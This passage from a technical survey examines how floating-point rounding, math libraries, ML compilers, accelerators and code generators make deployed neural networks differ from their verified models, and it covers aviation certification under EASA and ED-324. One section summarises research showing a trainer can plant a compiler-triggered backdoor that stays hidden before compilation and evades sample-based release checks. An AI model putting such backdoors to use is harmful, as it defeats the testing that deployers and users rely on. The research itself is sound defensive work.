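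A library update can therefore change a program's results even when its source code stays the same. In December 2024, the developers of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, replaced its 32-bit `tanhf` with a version from CORE-MATH, a project that writes correctly rounded functions. Until then, glibc's test files had allowed the old function an error of two units in the last digit on some processors. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, 2025) reports that glibc had 31 correctly rounded 32-bit functions by September 2025.

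Correct rounding helps verification a great deal because it permits exactly one result for each input. Two correctly rounded libraries always agree, so a proof that assumes one also covers the other. But the library code can still have bugs. A 2026 update to glibc corrects its hyperbolic sine in 64-bit arithmetic, which had returned wrong results for some inputs larger than about 36.7.

Manino and colleagues tried giving the verifiers the missing code. They added the source of the functions to each task, first from MUSL, a small C library, and then from CORE-MATH. Only 180 of the 912 tasks call such functions, but the totals changed considerably. Each cell gives correct verdicts, then wrong ones:

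| Verifier | No library code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| CPAchecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |

Adding the library code removed most of CBMC's and Pinaka's false alarms, and they lost few correct verdicts. CBMC still made 25 errors with MUSL, probably nearly all on the logic-formula networks, which don't call the library. ESBMC did slightly worse than before, perhaps because it already contains parts of MUSL and now had more code to analyse. PeSCo gave 17 more false proofs. UAutomizer and DIVINE stopped giving verdicts with either library.

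MUSL helped CBMC and Pinaka more than CORE-MATH did, even though CORE-MATH is more accurate. CORE-MATH often computes in 64 bits and rounds at the end, so the solver has to handle longer numbers.

Supplying the code also makes the verdict specific to that code. If a proof includes MUSL's `tanhf` and the manufacturer links the product to another library, the proof carries over only if the two libraries' `tanhf` functions agree on every input that can occur.

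### Fewer wrong verdicts, and fewer verdicts

When Manino and colleagues tested six verifiers on the first version of the benchmark in 2023, PeSCo gave a verdict on all 607 tasks and got 383 wrong, which is worse than guessing. ESBMC got 255 right and 177 wrong. SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers, then added the benchmark for its 2024 edition. Entrants can see the tasks in advance, and several developers told Manino and colleagues that they had fixed many of their tools' errors before the competition.

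The old versions of ESBMC, run on the 912 newer tasks, show how much changed:

| SV-COMP edition | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The 2023 version gave by far the most correct verdicts, but 210 of its 555 "holds" verdicts were false. The developers traced the jump in 2022 to a mistake in their implementation of k-induction, a method for proving facts about loops regardless of how many times they repeat. Nobody had noticed the mistake until NeuroCodeBench came out. The 2025 version solved more tasks than the 2024 one but brought back ten false proofs. The 2026 version gave no false proofs but timed out on 798 tasks.

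Version 2.0 entered SV-COMP in 2026. A tool scores 2 points for a correct "holds" and 1 for a correct "violated", and loses 32 for a false proof and 16 for a false alarm (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). Unlike the network competition, SV-COMP has an expected answer for every task, so it can penalise a false proof even if no other tool finds a counterexample. But it doesn't require evidence for a "holds" verdict on floating-point programs, so a correct guess earns full points.

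SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* lists the network programs in a category called Floats, along with other numerical code. ESBMC came first in that category, with 1,009 of a possible 2,371 points (SV-COMP, 2026). CBMC scored −785 and Pinaka −351, although neither had a team supporting its entry. The scores don't show how well the tools did on networks alone. The category also can't include all of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has 462 violations, because only 429 of the category's 1,400 tasks are violations. Manino and colleagues report that some verifiers improved after version 2.0 entered the competition, but less than they had in 2024.

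### Below the C source

A proof about C source assumes that each operation rounds once, to 32 bits, in the order written. The C99 standard doesn't guarantee this, since it leaves the accuracy of even addition and multiplication to the implementation. A compiler may therefore use fused instructions or hold intermediate results in a wider format. The wider format can make the toy classifier's counterexample at 0.75 disappear. Either choice can make a correct verdict on the source wrong for the machine code, even when the compiler has no bugs.

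The C files in the benchmark are single-threaded, so a proof about them doesn't cover parallel hardware that adds numbers in a varying order. The proof also doesn't cover an ordinary processor when the software replaces very small results with zero, as TensorFlow does.

These gaps are narrowest on microcontrollers, where networks are often small enough to run as plain C on a single core. A manufacturer can build the product from the same file that the verifier checked, using a fixed compiler and library. Manino and colleagues chose microcontroller code for this benchmark partly because small networks are the norm there.

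## Compilers that change a network's outputs

Most networks reach their hardware through a machine-learning compiler, such as the PyTorch compiler or Apache TVM, rather than as plain C. The compiler turns a trained network into machine code for a particular processor. ONNX Runtime, which the verification competition uses to test counterexamples, does some of the same work. All three rearrange a network's arithmetic to make it faster, which changes where rounding occurs.

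### From a graph to machine code

A compiler of this kind works in four steps:

1. *Capture:* it records the network as a graph of operations.
2. *Rewrite:* it simplifies the graph, for example by computing in advance anything that depends only on constants, or by fusing neighbouring operations into one.
3. *Choose kernels:* for each remaining operation it picks or generates a kernel, which is a routine for one kind of processor, and decides how to divide the loops among cores. TVM can tune these choices automatically.
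4. *Emit:* it produces the machine code.

Fusing operations saves time mainly because the program no longer has to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. *te-comp* (Ngo, 2026) describes a compiler for microcontrollers that takes the 11 operations that make up each normalisation layer of a small language model in the input format and replaces them with one. The model has 17 such layers, so this change alone removes 170 intermediate results.

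Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. Their network has two operations. The first computes 0.1x + 0.3, and the second subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. TVM fuses them:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes 0.1x + 0.2

On the real numbers these are the same function. In 32-bit arithmetic they can differ, for example at x = 2. If the compiler works out the new constant in 32-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.200000018, and the two versions run as follows:

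| Step | Original | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply x by 0.1 | 0.200000003 | 0.200000003 |
| Add the constant | 0.500000015, rounded to 0.5 | 0.400000021, rounded to 0.400000036 |
| Subtract 0.1 | 0.399999999, rounded to 0.400000006 | not needed |

The outputs are neighbouring 32-bit numbers, about 0.00000003 apart. The compiler could instead store 0.200000003, the closest 32-bit number to 0.2. The two versions would then agree at x = 2 but differ at x = 0, where the original returns 0.200000018. If the weight stays at 0.1, no 32-bit constant reproduces the original's outputs at both inputs.

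The choice of kernel has a similar effect. Dividing a sum among several cores regroups its terms, which is enough to reverse the toy classifier's prediction.

### Three degrees of equivalence

Write M(x) for the scores that a network returns before compilation and C(x) for the scores afterwards. Chen and colleagues define three ways in which the two can be equivalent:

- *Semantic equivalence:* M(x) = C(x) for every input x.
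- *Decision equivalence:* M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring class for every input x.
- *Observable decision equivalence:* M(x) and C(x) have the same highest-scoring class for every x in a finite set of tested inputs, usually a random sample.

Semantic equivalence implies decision equivalence, which implies observable decision equivalence. With semantic equivalence, every property proven of M's outputs would also hold for the compiled network's outputs. Decision equivalence would preserve a robustness certificate, which concerns only the predicted class, but not a limit on the scores. Observable decision equivalence covers only the tested inputs. Even semantic equivalence would leave part of the implementation gap open, because M is already a floating-point program, not the exact-arithmetic model.

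Chen and colleagues tested the PyTorch compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime on three image classifiers, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. For each of the 18 combinations, they ran 100 random test images through the network before and after compilation. None of the compilers achieved semantic equivalence, because the outputs differed in every combination, although the predicted labels agreed on all 100 images each time.

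The paper puts the largest output differences between 10^-12 and 10^-6. The low end looks too small for 32-bit outputs of ordinary size, since neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 10^-7 apart. The paper gives the differences as logarithms without stating the base, and if they are natural logarithms, the differences range from about 0.00001 to 0.002.

Chen and colleagues also showed that someone who trains a network can make it behave normally before compilation and misbehave afterwards, without modifying the compiler. As a baseline, they compiled six ordinary networks and compared labels before and after compilation on complete test sets of 10,000 images. At least one label changed in 22 of the 36 combinations of network, compiler and processor. The lowest agreement was 99.94%, or about six changed labels in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 100 images has about a 6% chance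 of containing at least one change.

### Agreement on a sample as a release test

Chen and colleagues then searched for label changes in 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They had not trained or altered these models. They adjusted an image until the two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled model chose a different class.

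If the label changed, they kept replacing the less important pixels with random values as long as the effect persisted in more than 80% of trials. They searched 100 models, including Microsoft's ResNet-50, which has almost 230 million downloads, and found such patterns for 31. In one example they could randomise 25,373 pixels. This is more surprising than the existence of label-changing inputs, because random changes to so many pixels would normally move the scores by far more than a rounding error.

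The search covered only the PyTorch compiler on a GPU, with 100 starting images. It found no pattern for the other 69 models, but that doesn't prove their compiled versions always agree with the originals.

Further training didn't remove the problem either. Chen and colleagues retrained three smaller networks and repeated the search with 1,000 inputs each. They still found 88, 98 and 126 patterns that changed the label. This is expected because any classifier has boundaries between its classes, and retraining only moves them.

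Before releasing a compiled network, an engineer can check whether it gives the same labels as the original on a random sample of inputs. If none of 100 labels changes, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar inputs would change label. That may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but random sampling provides almost no evidence about the worst-case inputs that a robustness certificate has to cover.

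A sample test is more useful for catching large faults such as misplaced weights, although Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect even the compiler fault in the code that serves its model Claude. The test would be more informative if it recorded scores as well as labels. If the top two scores for an image are 0.5 apart and compilation changes each by 0.00001, its label stays the same, and an engineer can concentrate on images with narrower margins.

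A proven limit on how much compilation can change any score would also cover untested inputs, by the margin argument in the first section. Murray's rounding bounds are a start, but they apply to a machine that uses the original weights and biases, and fusion changes these. Chen and colleagues report that existing verification methods for these compilers look mainly for logical mistakes and support only a limited set of transformations. Fusing 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.2 is not a logical mistake, so these methods could miss its effect on the scores.

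### One definition for running and proving

Another approach is to write the network once, in a language that can both run it and state theorems about it. George and colleagues built TorchLean in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. A user writes a network much as in PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph in which every operation has a fixed shape and a mathematical definition. The same graph can run on real numbers for theorems, 32-bit numbers for execution, and intervals for verification.

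Nobody has to export the network to a separate tool, so the verifier and the program can't end up with different padding or a missing branch. Explicit number types also expose rewrites that are safe only for real numbers. For example, computing log(e^100) overflows in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic because e^100, about 2.7 × 10^43, is too large to represent, but an algebraically equivalent formula can avoid computing e^100.

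The guarantee is stronger for some parts than for others:

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Translation from program to graph | proved for simple forward programs, not for every program a user could write |
| Interval and linear bounds | proved for some operations |
| Certificates from outside verifiers | a small Lean program checks them |
| 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean | proved to match exact calculation followed by rounding, as long as nothing overflows or becomes NaN |
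| 32-bit arithmetic on the actual processor | trusted |
| GPU kernels | tested or trusted |

The last two rows matter most for a deployed network. A GPU kernel is C or CUDA code outside Lean, and it often calls Nvidia's libraries. Lean's proof checker can't inspect that code, the driver or the order in which the GPU adds numbers. For each GPU operation, TorchLean therefore states the condition that the result must match the 32-bit definition, exactly or within a tolerance, for stated shapes, memory layouts and rounding settings. George and colleagues test some of these conditions and record the rest as assumptions. If the match is only within a tolerance, the remaining difference can still change the label when two scores are nearly tied.

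TorchLean includes a proof that FlashAttention, a fast GPU method for the attention layers in language models, equals ordinary attention. A reader could easily overestimate what this theorem proves. In the simplified code that George and colleagues print, the definition of the fast version calls the ordinary one and ignores the settings that divide the work into tiles, so the two are equal by definition. George and colleagues are clear that the theorem doesn't verify a particular GPU implementation, which they test separately.

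TorchLean was also tested on 30 robustness queries in the competition's format. Its own methods proved at most 6, and the faster one took 14 seconds. An outside verifier found bounds good enough to prove 13 in about 8 seconds. TorchLean accepts the verifier's results only after its checker replays them. For speed, the checks on these queries used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers. The proof kernel can't verify that arithmetic, so the results still depend on trusting it.

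Using the fully defined 32-bit arithmetic instead is extremely slow. In one stage of training a neural controller, a search for states that violate a stability condition took 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, about 80,000 times longer. At that speed, the arithmetic is practical as a reference for small tests, but not in a product.

### Proving that an accelerator does the right operation

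A specialised chip may offer an entire layer as a single built-in operation. To use it, the compiler replaces part of the network's code with a few commands that configure and start the chip. A wrong setting or a misunderstanding of what the operation does would affect every network that uses it.

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, September 2026) presents Bolt, a method for proving such replacements correct. Bolt compares the original code with a formal model of the hardware, which describes how each command changes the chip's registers and memory. The comparison is difficult because the two are structured very differently. On FlexASR, a speech-recognition accelerator, a linear layer has 5 loops in the compiler's code and 28 in the hardware model, nested up to seven deep. Many of the extra loops only move data.

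Bolt's proof has three stages:

1. *Align.* The user rewrites the compiler's code until its loops match the hardware loops that do the calculating. The linear layer took 29 rewrites.
2. *Relate.* The user states where the hardware keeps each value. Suppose two processing units compute four outputs each. Counting from 0, output 6 in the original code is output 2 of unit 1, and in general original[4p + q] = unit[p][q].
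3. *Verify.* Bolt combines both programs into one that runs them side by side. The solver Z3 then proves that if the stated matches hold before a pass through a loop, they still hold after it.

The matches make the problem much easier. On the smallest test case, Bolt finished in one second, while a leading automatic tool given the same combined program without the matches did not finish in a day.

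Gaonkar and colleagues tried six replacements on two accelerators and proved all six, four of them at the sizes of the real hardware:

| Operation | Largest size proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling by sum | real hardware | 6 minutes |
| Pooling by maximum | real hardware | 5 minutes |
| Pooling by mean | real hardware | 7 minutes |
| Linear layer | scaled down | 5.1 hours |
| Convolution | scaled down | 7 minutes |
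| Convolution added to earlier results | real hardware | 5.7 hours |

Proofs for larger versions of the linear layer and the ordinary convolution exceeded the six-hour limit. The scaled-down versions keep the same loops and memory arrangement, so proving them correct would probably reveal most mistakes, but those proofs don't cover the real chip. Each proof also covers only one set of layer sizes.

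Bolt doesn't examine rounding. FlexASR has its own number format, and Bolt treats multiplication in that format as an unknown function for which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is enough to prove that the right numbers reach the right operations, but not to establish how close the results are to those of the original network.

The rewriting stage goes further and leaves out rounding. One rule replaces multiplication of real numbers with the accelerator's multiplication, as if both gave the same answer. Others regroup sums and replace a − a with 0. Rules like these would reduce the toy classifier's 2^24 + x − 2^24 to x and hide the error that changes its prediction. The method depends on the user applying correct rules, and Gaonkar and colleagues suggest checking them with other tools. But a tool that checked them over the real numbers would also accept these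 rules.

A complete argument for an accelerator would therefore need Bolt's proof, a separate bound on the rounding error, and evidence that the physical chip matches its formal model.

### What code generators for microcontrollers test

Microcontrollers should be an easier target because the networks are small, most use 8-bit integers, and several recent tools generate readable C. However, the papers on two of these tools cover speed and memory in much more detail than agreement with the original network.

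Ngo released te-comp in November 2026. It reads a TensorFlow Lite model and writes all the C code needed to run it. To check the results, Ngo ran 10 image classifiers on 10 test images each and compared every output with TensorFlow Lite's reference program. This uncovered five numerical bugs:

- wrong rounding when converting a sum back to 8 bits
- misplaced padding around images
- mishandled negative scale factors
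- an inaccurate approximation of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities
- wrong rounding when averaging neighbouring values

After Ngo fixed them, 65% to 85% of each network's output values still differed from the reference by at least one unit. The largest differences were 2 to 9 units on a scale of 256. Ngo attributes the differences to rounding between layers. Each operation is off by at most 1 or 2 units, but the networks convert their sums back to 8 bits about 50 times. The order of addition doesn't change an integer sum, but two programs still have to round the same way to give the same output.

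For every network, te-comp and the reference program classified the same number of images correctly, either 9 or 10 out of 10. For the six networks where both got all 10 right, their labels must have agreed. For the other four, each program misclassified one image, but not necessarily the same one. Even if two programs agree on 10 random images, their true disagreement rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

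The comparison ran on an ordinary computer, with te-comp set to produce generic code. For an Arm microcontroller, te-comp generates different kernels, which use an instruction that multiplies two pairs of numbers at once. These kernels should give the same sums, but the comparison did not run them. Ngo did run a small language model on a real chip, and reports its memory use and its speed, about one token (word fragment) per second.

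*A lightweight C Code Generator for Heterogeneous TinyML Systems* (Liu, Vogginger and Mayr, 2025) describes a generator that changes a network's weights to suit a radar chip. The chip's accelerator can't multiply by the scale factors that a quantised network needs for rescaling. The generator therefore splits each factor into a power of two, which the accelerator can apply by shifting bits, and a number between 0.5 and 1, by which the generator multiplies the weights in advance.

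For example, a factor of 0.003 is 0.768 divided by 2^8. Multiplying a weight of 85 by 0.768 gives 65.28, which the generator has to store as a whole number such as 65, for an error of 0.4%. A weight of 1 becomes 0.768, which the generator has to store as 0 or 1. Shrinking the weights can lose up to one bit of precision. The generator also folds the biases into the weights, which introduces further error.

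A network that tells cars, cyclists and pedestrians apart, with 9,704 weights and biases, ran in 630 microseconds when compiled this way, compared with 1,470 for TVM's version for microcontrollers using the same accelerator. Liu and colleagues write that the effect on accuracy "remains minimal", but they give no figures for it. Their benchmark compares running time, program size and lines of hand-written code.

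Because of these changes, even an exact proof about the integer weights in the TensorFlow Lite file does not apply to the weights on the chip. The generator also replaces the final softmax with a search for the largest score. This preserves the predicted class, but the program no longer outputs probabilities, so any proven limit on them cannot be applied to its output.

Both tools produce C code, but the networks are too large for the software verifiers in the previous section to check it directly. The image classifiers that Ngo compiled have between 370,000 and 1.7 million parameters.

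An easier improvement would be to compare the generated code with the reference after every layer, on the target chip and with many more inputs. Ngo suggests checking the rounding at each intermediate layer to reduce the remaining differences. Bit-exact agreement is a realistic goal for integer networks, and if a generator can't achieve it, its developer could at least publish a bound on the difference. Developers of aviation software need stronger evidence that generated code matches its model, and ACETONE is a C code generator designed for that setting.

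## Airborne certification and its separate checks of model and implementation

Aviation authorities plan to check a neural network twice, once as a trained model and again as the program that runs on the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes how in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, dated 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It lists the objectives that a company seeking approval should expect to meet and the kinds of evidence the agency expects to accept, but it isn't law.

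### Two Vs joined into a W

Engineers usually draw aircraft software development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the code, and the right side runs up from tests of each part to tests of the whole. Neural networks fit this process poorly because training sets their weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. EASA and the company Daedalean therefore adapted the V into a W. In the first V, a team gathers data, trains the network and verifies the trained model. In the second, it turns that model into a program for the aircraft's hardware and verifies the program.

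Many of the concept paper's objectives come in pairs, one for each V:

| Evidence | Trained model | Program on board |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the test data | LM-09 | IMP-08 |
| Stability when inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise | LM-12 | IMP-09 |
| Robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog | LM-13 | IMP-10 |
| Confirmation that the checks are complete | LM-16 | IMP-12 |

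A robustness certificate would mostly support the stability objectives, because it covers small changes to an input. The agency calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but says they are currently limited to local evaluations. It suggests using the kind of solver behind MIPVerify to search for misleading inputs, which the team can add to the training data.

Three more objectives deal directly with the step from model to program:

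- *IMP-04:* The applicant must list every "post-training model transformation (conversion, optimisation)" and check how it affects behaviour and performance.
- *IMP-06:* The applicant must verify that the transformation "has not adversely altered the defined model properties". The agency expects this to need special methods, such as formal ones.
- *IMP-07:* The applicant must list the differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the program, such as different mathematical libraries, and assess their effects. An applicant who verifies all the model's properties on the target platform can skip this step.

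The concept paper lists fixed-point arithmetic and Winograd convolution among its examples of acceptable optimisations, as long as they don't affect the model's behaviour beyond an agreed tolerance. Both are riskier than their inclusion suggests. Winograd produced the most counterexamples in Jia and Rinard's attacks, and when Giacobbe and colleagues converted a classifier to 6 bits, a quarter of the images they compared went from robust to vulnerable. A company that compared only accuracy on test data could miss both effects. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, the applicant has to return to the first V and verify the changed model.

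### Rules and standards still in draft

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had still not issued its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present.

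The more detailed engineering process is supposed to come from an industry standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International, has worked on it since 2019. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot that ended in April 2025. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. But EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report that June, and neither organization appears to have announced its publication by early December.

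The standard's first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in service. It will also go no higher than assurance level C. Aviation ranks software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety, and C is for failures with "major" consequences. The committee says this cap protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cap also excludes the systems for which a proof would be most valuable.

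### The model description

Between the two Vs, ED-324 places a document called the machine learning model description (MLMD). The MLMD specifies every operation in the trained network and how the operations connect, but omits details that matter only for training, such as the learning rate. The team that writes the on-board program works from this description.

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) shows why a loose description of a model isn't enough, using the example of max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. If a row of pixels has the values 1, 5 and 2, and each window covers two pixels and then moves two to the right, the row is one pixel too short. The software has to pad it with a blank, which never counts as the largest value.

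| Framework | Padding | Windows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, "same" padding | one blank on the right | (1, 5) and (2, blank) | 5, 2 |
| PyTorch, padding of 1 | one blank at each end | (blank, 1) and (5, 2) | 1, 5 |

This difference comes from padding, not rounding. PyTorch's padding setting always adds blanks at both ends, so it can't match the Keras version by itself. Gauffriau and colleagues solve this by adding a separate padding layer before the pooling.

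The description also has to work when a network is split across several processors. On a chip with Arm cores and an FPGA, for example, the part of the network on the cores has to follow the software standard DO-178C, and the part on the FPGA the hardware standard DO-254. Gauffriau and colleagues represent the network as a Petri net, a diagram in which an operation can start only when a token has arrived for each of its inputs. They prove that the separate parts, once connected, behave like the original network.

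### Exact and approximate replication

The question that most affects an applicant's costs is how closely the program must match the trained model. Gauffriau and colleagues understood the aim of the 2023 draft to be that the on-board computer should reproduce the training framework's execution exactly. By 2025, Valot and colleagues described the objectives as open to interpretation and proposed a tolerance instead. Claire Pagetti of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA is an author of both papers. EASA's concept paper also instructs applicants to state a tolerance for comparing the program's outputs with the model's.

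Exact replication means bit-exact agreement, level 3 on the scale in the first section. The applicant has to find out in what order the training framework adds numbers and how it approximates functions such as tanh, and then make the on-board code, compiler and processor do the same. The evidence is this detailed specification and a comparison showing that every output matches bit for bit. In return, the applicant doesn't have to repeat the checks from the first V. Valot and colleagues consider this procedure very costly, and it works for only one version of a framework that changes regularly.

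They also define bit-exact replication over a set of test inputs, so a proof about the model carries over only if the specification shows that both programs perform the same operations in the same order.

Approximate replication needs a justified tolerance. Let R be the worst acceptable value of some quality measure, such as the largest error on the test data. The method splits the work in two:

1. The team that trained the network shows that it beats R by some budget g.
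2. The team that writes the on-board program shows that no output differs from the trained model's by more than ε.

The tolerance ε must be small enough to use up at most g. This is simple for the largest error, because changing an output by ε can increase its error by at most ε. If the limit is 1.0 and the trained network's largest error is 0.55, ε can be as large as 0.45. The second team needs only the trained model's outputs and the value of ε, not the correct answers or the quality measures.

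### A helicopter's weight, from Keras to the cockpit computer

Most published work on formal methods for certification concerns the first V. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, applied such methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. It found that formal methods could assess the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended. The discussion is general and recommends no particular tool. In slides about the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) says one goal was to position the company as a technology leader in the area, so the project was not a disinterested test. A stability proof for the estimator would support LM-12, but the applicant would still need evidence about the onboard program for IMP-09.

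Valot and colleagues took two other networks through both Vs for Airbus Helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements taken at 16 points in time. The other estimates the loads on the aircraft and has three fully connected layers with ReLU.

The trained weight estimator was tested on 4,288 samples with eight quality measures. The strictest was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the network explains. The network scored 0.841 against a required 0.83, which gave a tolerance of 0.008 for each output. The tolerance for the load estimator was 0.015.

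Next, they exported both networks from Keras to ONNX. They had to modify the exported files because the code generators didn't accept all of the operations. None of the generators they considered supported the weight estimator's main type of layer, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a commercial design tool that generates C code. They generated the load estimator's code automatically, once with onnx2c and once with ACETONE. They compiled all the code for the NXP T1042, an embedded processor, with compiler optimisations turned off.

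Valot and colleagues tried the smaller number formats only on an Intel server because the T1042 can't run ONNX Runtime. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model and whether they accepted it.

| Number format | Machine | Weight estimator (tolerance 0.008) | Load estimator (tolerance 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | T1042 | 0.0000007, accepted | 0.0000007, accepted |
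| 16-bit floating point | server | 0.003, accepted | 0.002, accepted |
| 16-bit bfloat | server | 0.02, rejected | 0.01, rejected |
| 16-bit integer | server | 0.0004, accepted | 0.002, accepted |
| 14-bit integer | server | 0.002, accepted | 0.01, rejected |
| 12-bit integer | server | 0.02, rejected | 0.03, rejected |
| 10-bit integer | server | 0.03, rejected | 0.1, rejected |

Two of the rejected results for the load estimator are printed as 0.01, which is below the tolerance. The printed values may have lost a digit that put them above it.

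On the T1042, the differences were more than 10,000 times smaller than the tolerance. This is a strong argument against spending effort on exact replication, at least if the aim is to preserve average accuracy.

However, the tolerances themselves seem too generous. The formula for the possible loss of R² is

(ε² + 2ε × |bias|) / (variance of the true values),

where the bias is the average error, with positive and negative errors cancelling. This is correct if the on-board program shifts every output by the same amount. But if it can raise some outputs and lower others, the worst case moves each one further from the truth, and the average size of the errors has to replace the bias. For the weight estimator, that means 0.053 instead of 0.017. The tolerance then falls to about 0.003 for both networks. The 32-bit code still passes easily, but the weight estimator in 16-bit floating point becomes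 a borderline case.

A larger limitation is that this evidence comes from samples. A robustness proof carries over to the on-board program only if ε is a guaranteed bound for every input in the region. Murray's rounding bounds, which are meant for networks of the load estimator's type, could probably provide that guarantee for the load estimator. The weight estimator would need new theory for its layers.

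### Time and memory

A robustness proof covers how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, but not how long the program takes to run or whether it fits in memory. A collision warning can therefore be correct and still arrive too late. Under EASA's IMP-01, applicants therefore set separate requirements for processing power, latency, memory and worst-case execution time.

Worst-case execution time is the longest that a program can take on a given processor, for any input. Measurements give only the longest time observed, so a guaranteed limit usually comes from analysing the program's longest path and assuming the slowest possible time for each step.

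Neural networks suit this analysis well because most of them perform the same number of operations for every input. The example network of Gauffriau and colleagues starts with a layer that slides six 5-by-5 filters over a 32-by-32 image. Each filter fits in 28 × 28 positions, so the layer always needs 28 × 28 × 6 × 25 = 117,600 multiplications. If each multiplication takes at most 10 processor cycles, including the associated addition and memory access, the layer takes at most 1.2 milliseconds at 1 GHz. Memory is just as easy to calculate, since the layer's 150 weights take 32 bits each, or 600 bytes in total.

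Justifying the 10 cycles is the hard part. Gauffriau and colleagues write that the developer has to fix in advance which processor does which work, where all the data goes in memory, and the sequence of operations. Ordinary deployment software makes many of these decisions while the program is running. They also require traceability, meaning that a person reading the generated code must be able to match it to the original model.

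ACETONE generates C code designed to meet such conditions on a single processor core. Researchers from ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse extend it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026). They treat the network as a set of tasks, some of which have to wait for the results of others, and use a solver to assign each task a core and a place in the schedule. For example, if a network has two independent branches that take 4 and 3 milliseconds, followed by a final layer that takes 1, one core needs 8 milliseconds, while two cores need 5 plus the time to exchange data. The researchers checked their code with worst-case timing analysis and experiments.

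The fixed sequence that makes timing predictable also fixes the order of every sum, so a verifier only has to cover that order. The compiler still has to preserve it. Valot and colleagues turned off compiler optimisations, which makes it easier to argue that the order is preserved but slows the program.

### A stricter version of ONNX

In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues compared several file formats and preferred NNEF to ONNX as the basis for a model description. NNEF is a readable text format whose developers had tried to define it formally. In 2025, Valot and colleagues chose ONNX because so many tools support it, but they found that its definitions of some operators lacked critical details. ONNX also records number types without defining what happens when a result is out of range, so it falls short of level 1 on their scale.

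The SONNX working group is trying to fix this with a safety-related profile, a restricted and more precise version of ONNX. According to Jenn, the aim is to meet certification needs without departing from the standard. Critical Software, a company in the group, says the work includes formal definitions of operators and properties that a computer can check. An early result is the code for *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper submitted to a 2026 symposium on AI verification. The code covers a small subset of operators, while SONNX aims for a complete set of verified software for running networks.

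A profile like this would specify details such as where a pooling layer puts its padding. To make the program bit-exact, it would also have to fix the order of additions and the approximation of each function, which would rule out many fast implementations. It will also need continual maintenance because ONNX keeps changing, as Roy and colleagues point out.

### The trouble with GPUs

Large networks usually run on GPUs, the hardest chips to certify. According to EASA, existing guidance covers FPGAs, custom chips and ordinary commercial processors, but not the "very complex interference mechanisms or non-deterministic pipelining" of GPUs and other AI accelerators. Interference occurs when one task slows another by competing for memory or other shared parts, which makes the worst-case execution time hard to bound. EASA says this hardware will need its own guidance.

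Deployment software also makes traceability and exact replication difficult. Gauffriau and colleagues write that deployment frameworks give little visibility into their internal calculations and may make small changes to a model, such as quantising a matrix multiplication at runtime. The fast routines come from libraries such as Nvidia's cuDNN and are hard or impossible to reproduce without those libraries.

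One answer is to do without a GPU or any other accelerator, as the multi-core version of ACETONE does. An ordinary processor should be fast enough for networks as small as the helicopter estimators or ACAS Xu, but it may be too slow for a large image network. Gauffriau and colleagues instead tried their method on Xavier, an Nvidia platform that includes a GPU. They believe their approach could meet DO-178C with some effort, but don't present a complete process for doing so.

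The ED-324 committee's slides group graphics processors (GPUs) with sensors and memory as hardware to treat as "random". In aviation, this usually means estimating how often a part will fail and designing the system to tolerate those failures. That covers a GPU that fails in flight, but not one that works as designed and adds the same numbers in a different order.

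## Claude on three kinds of chip and the faults its evaluations missed

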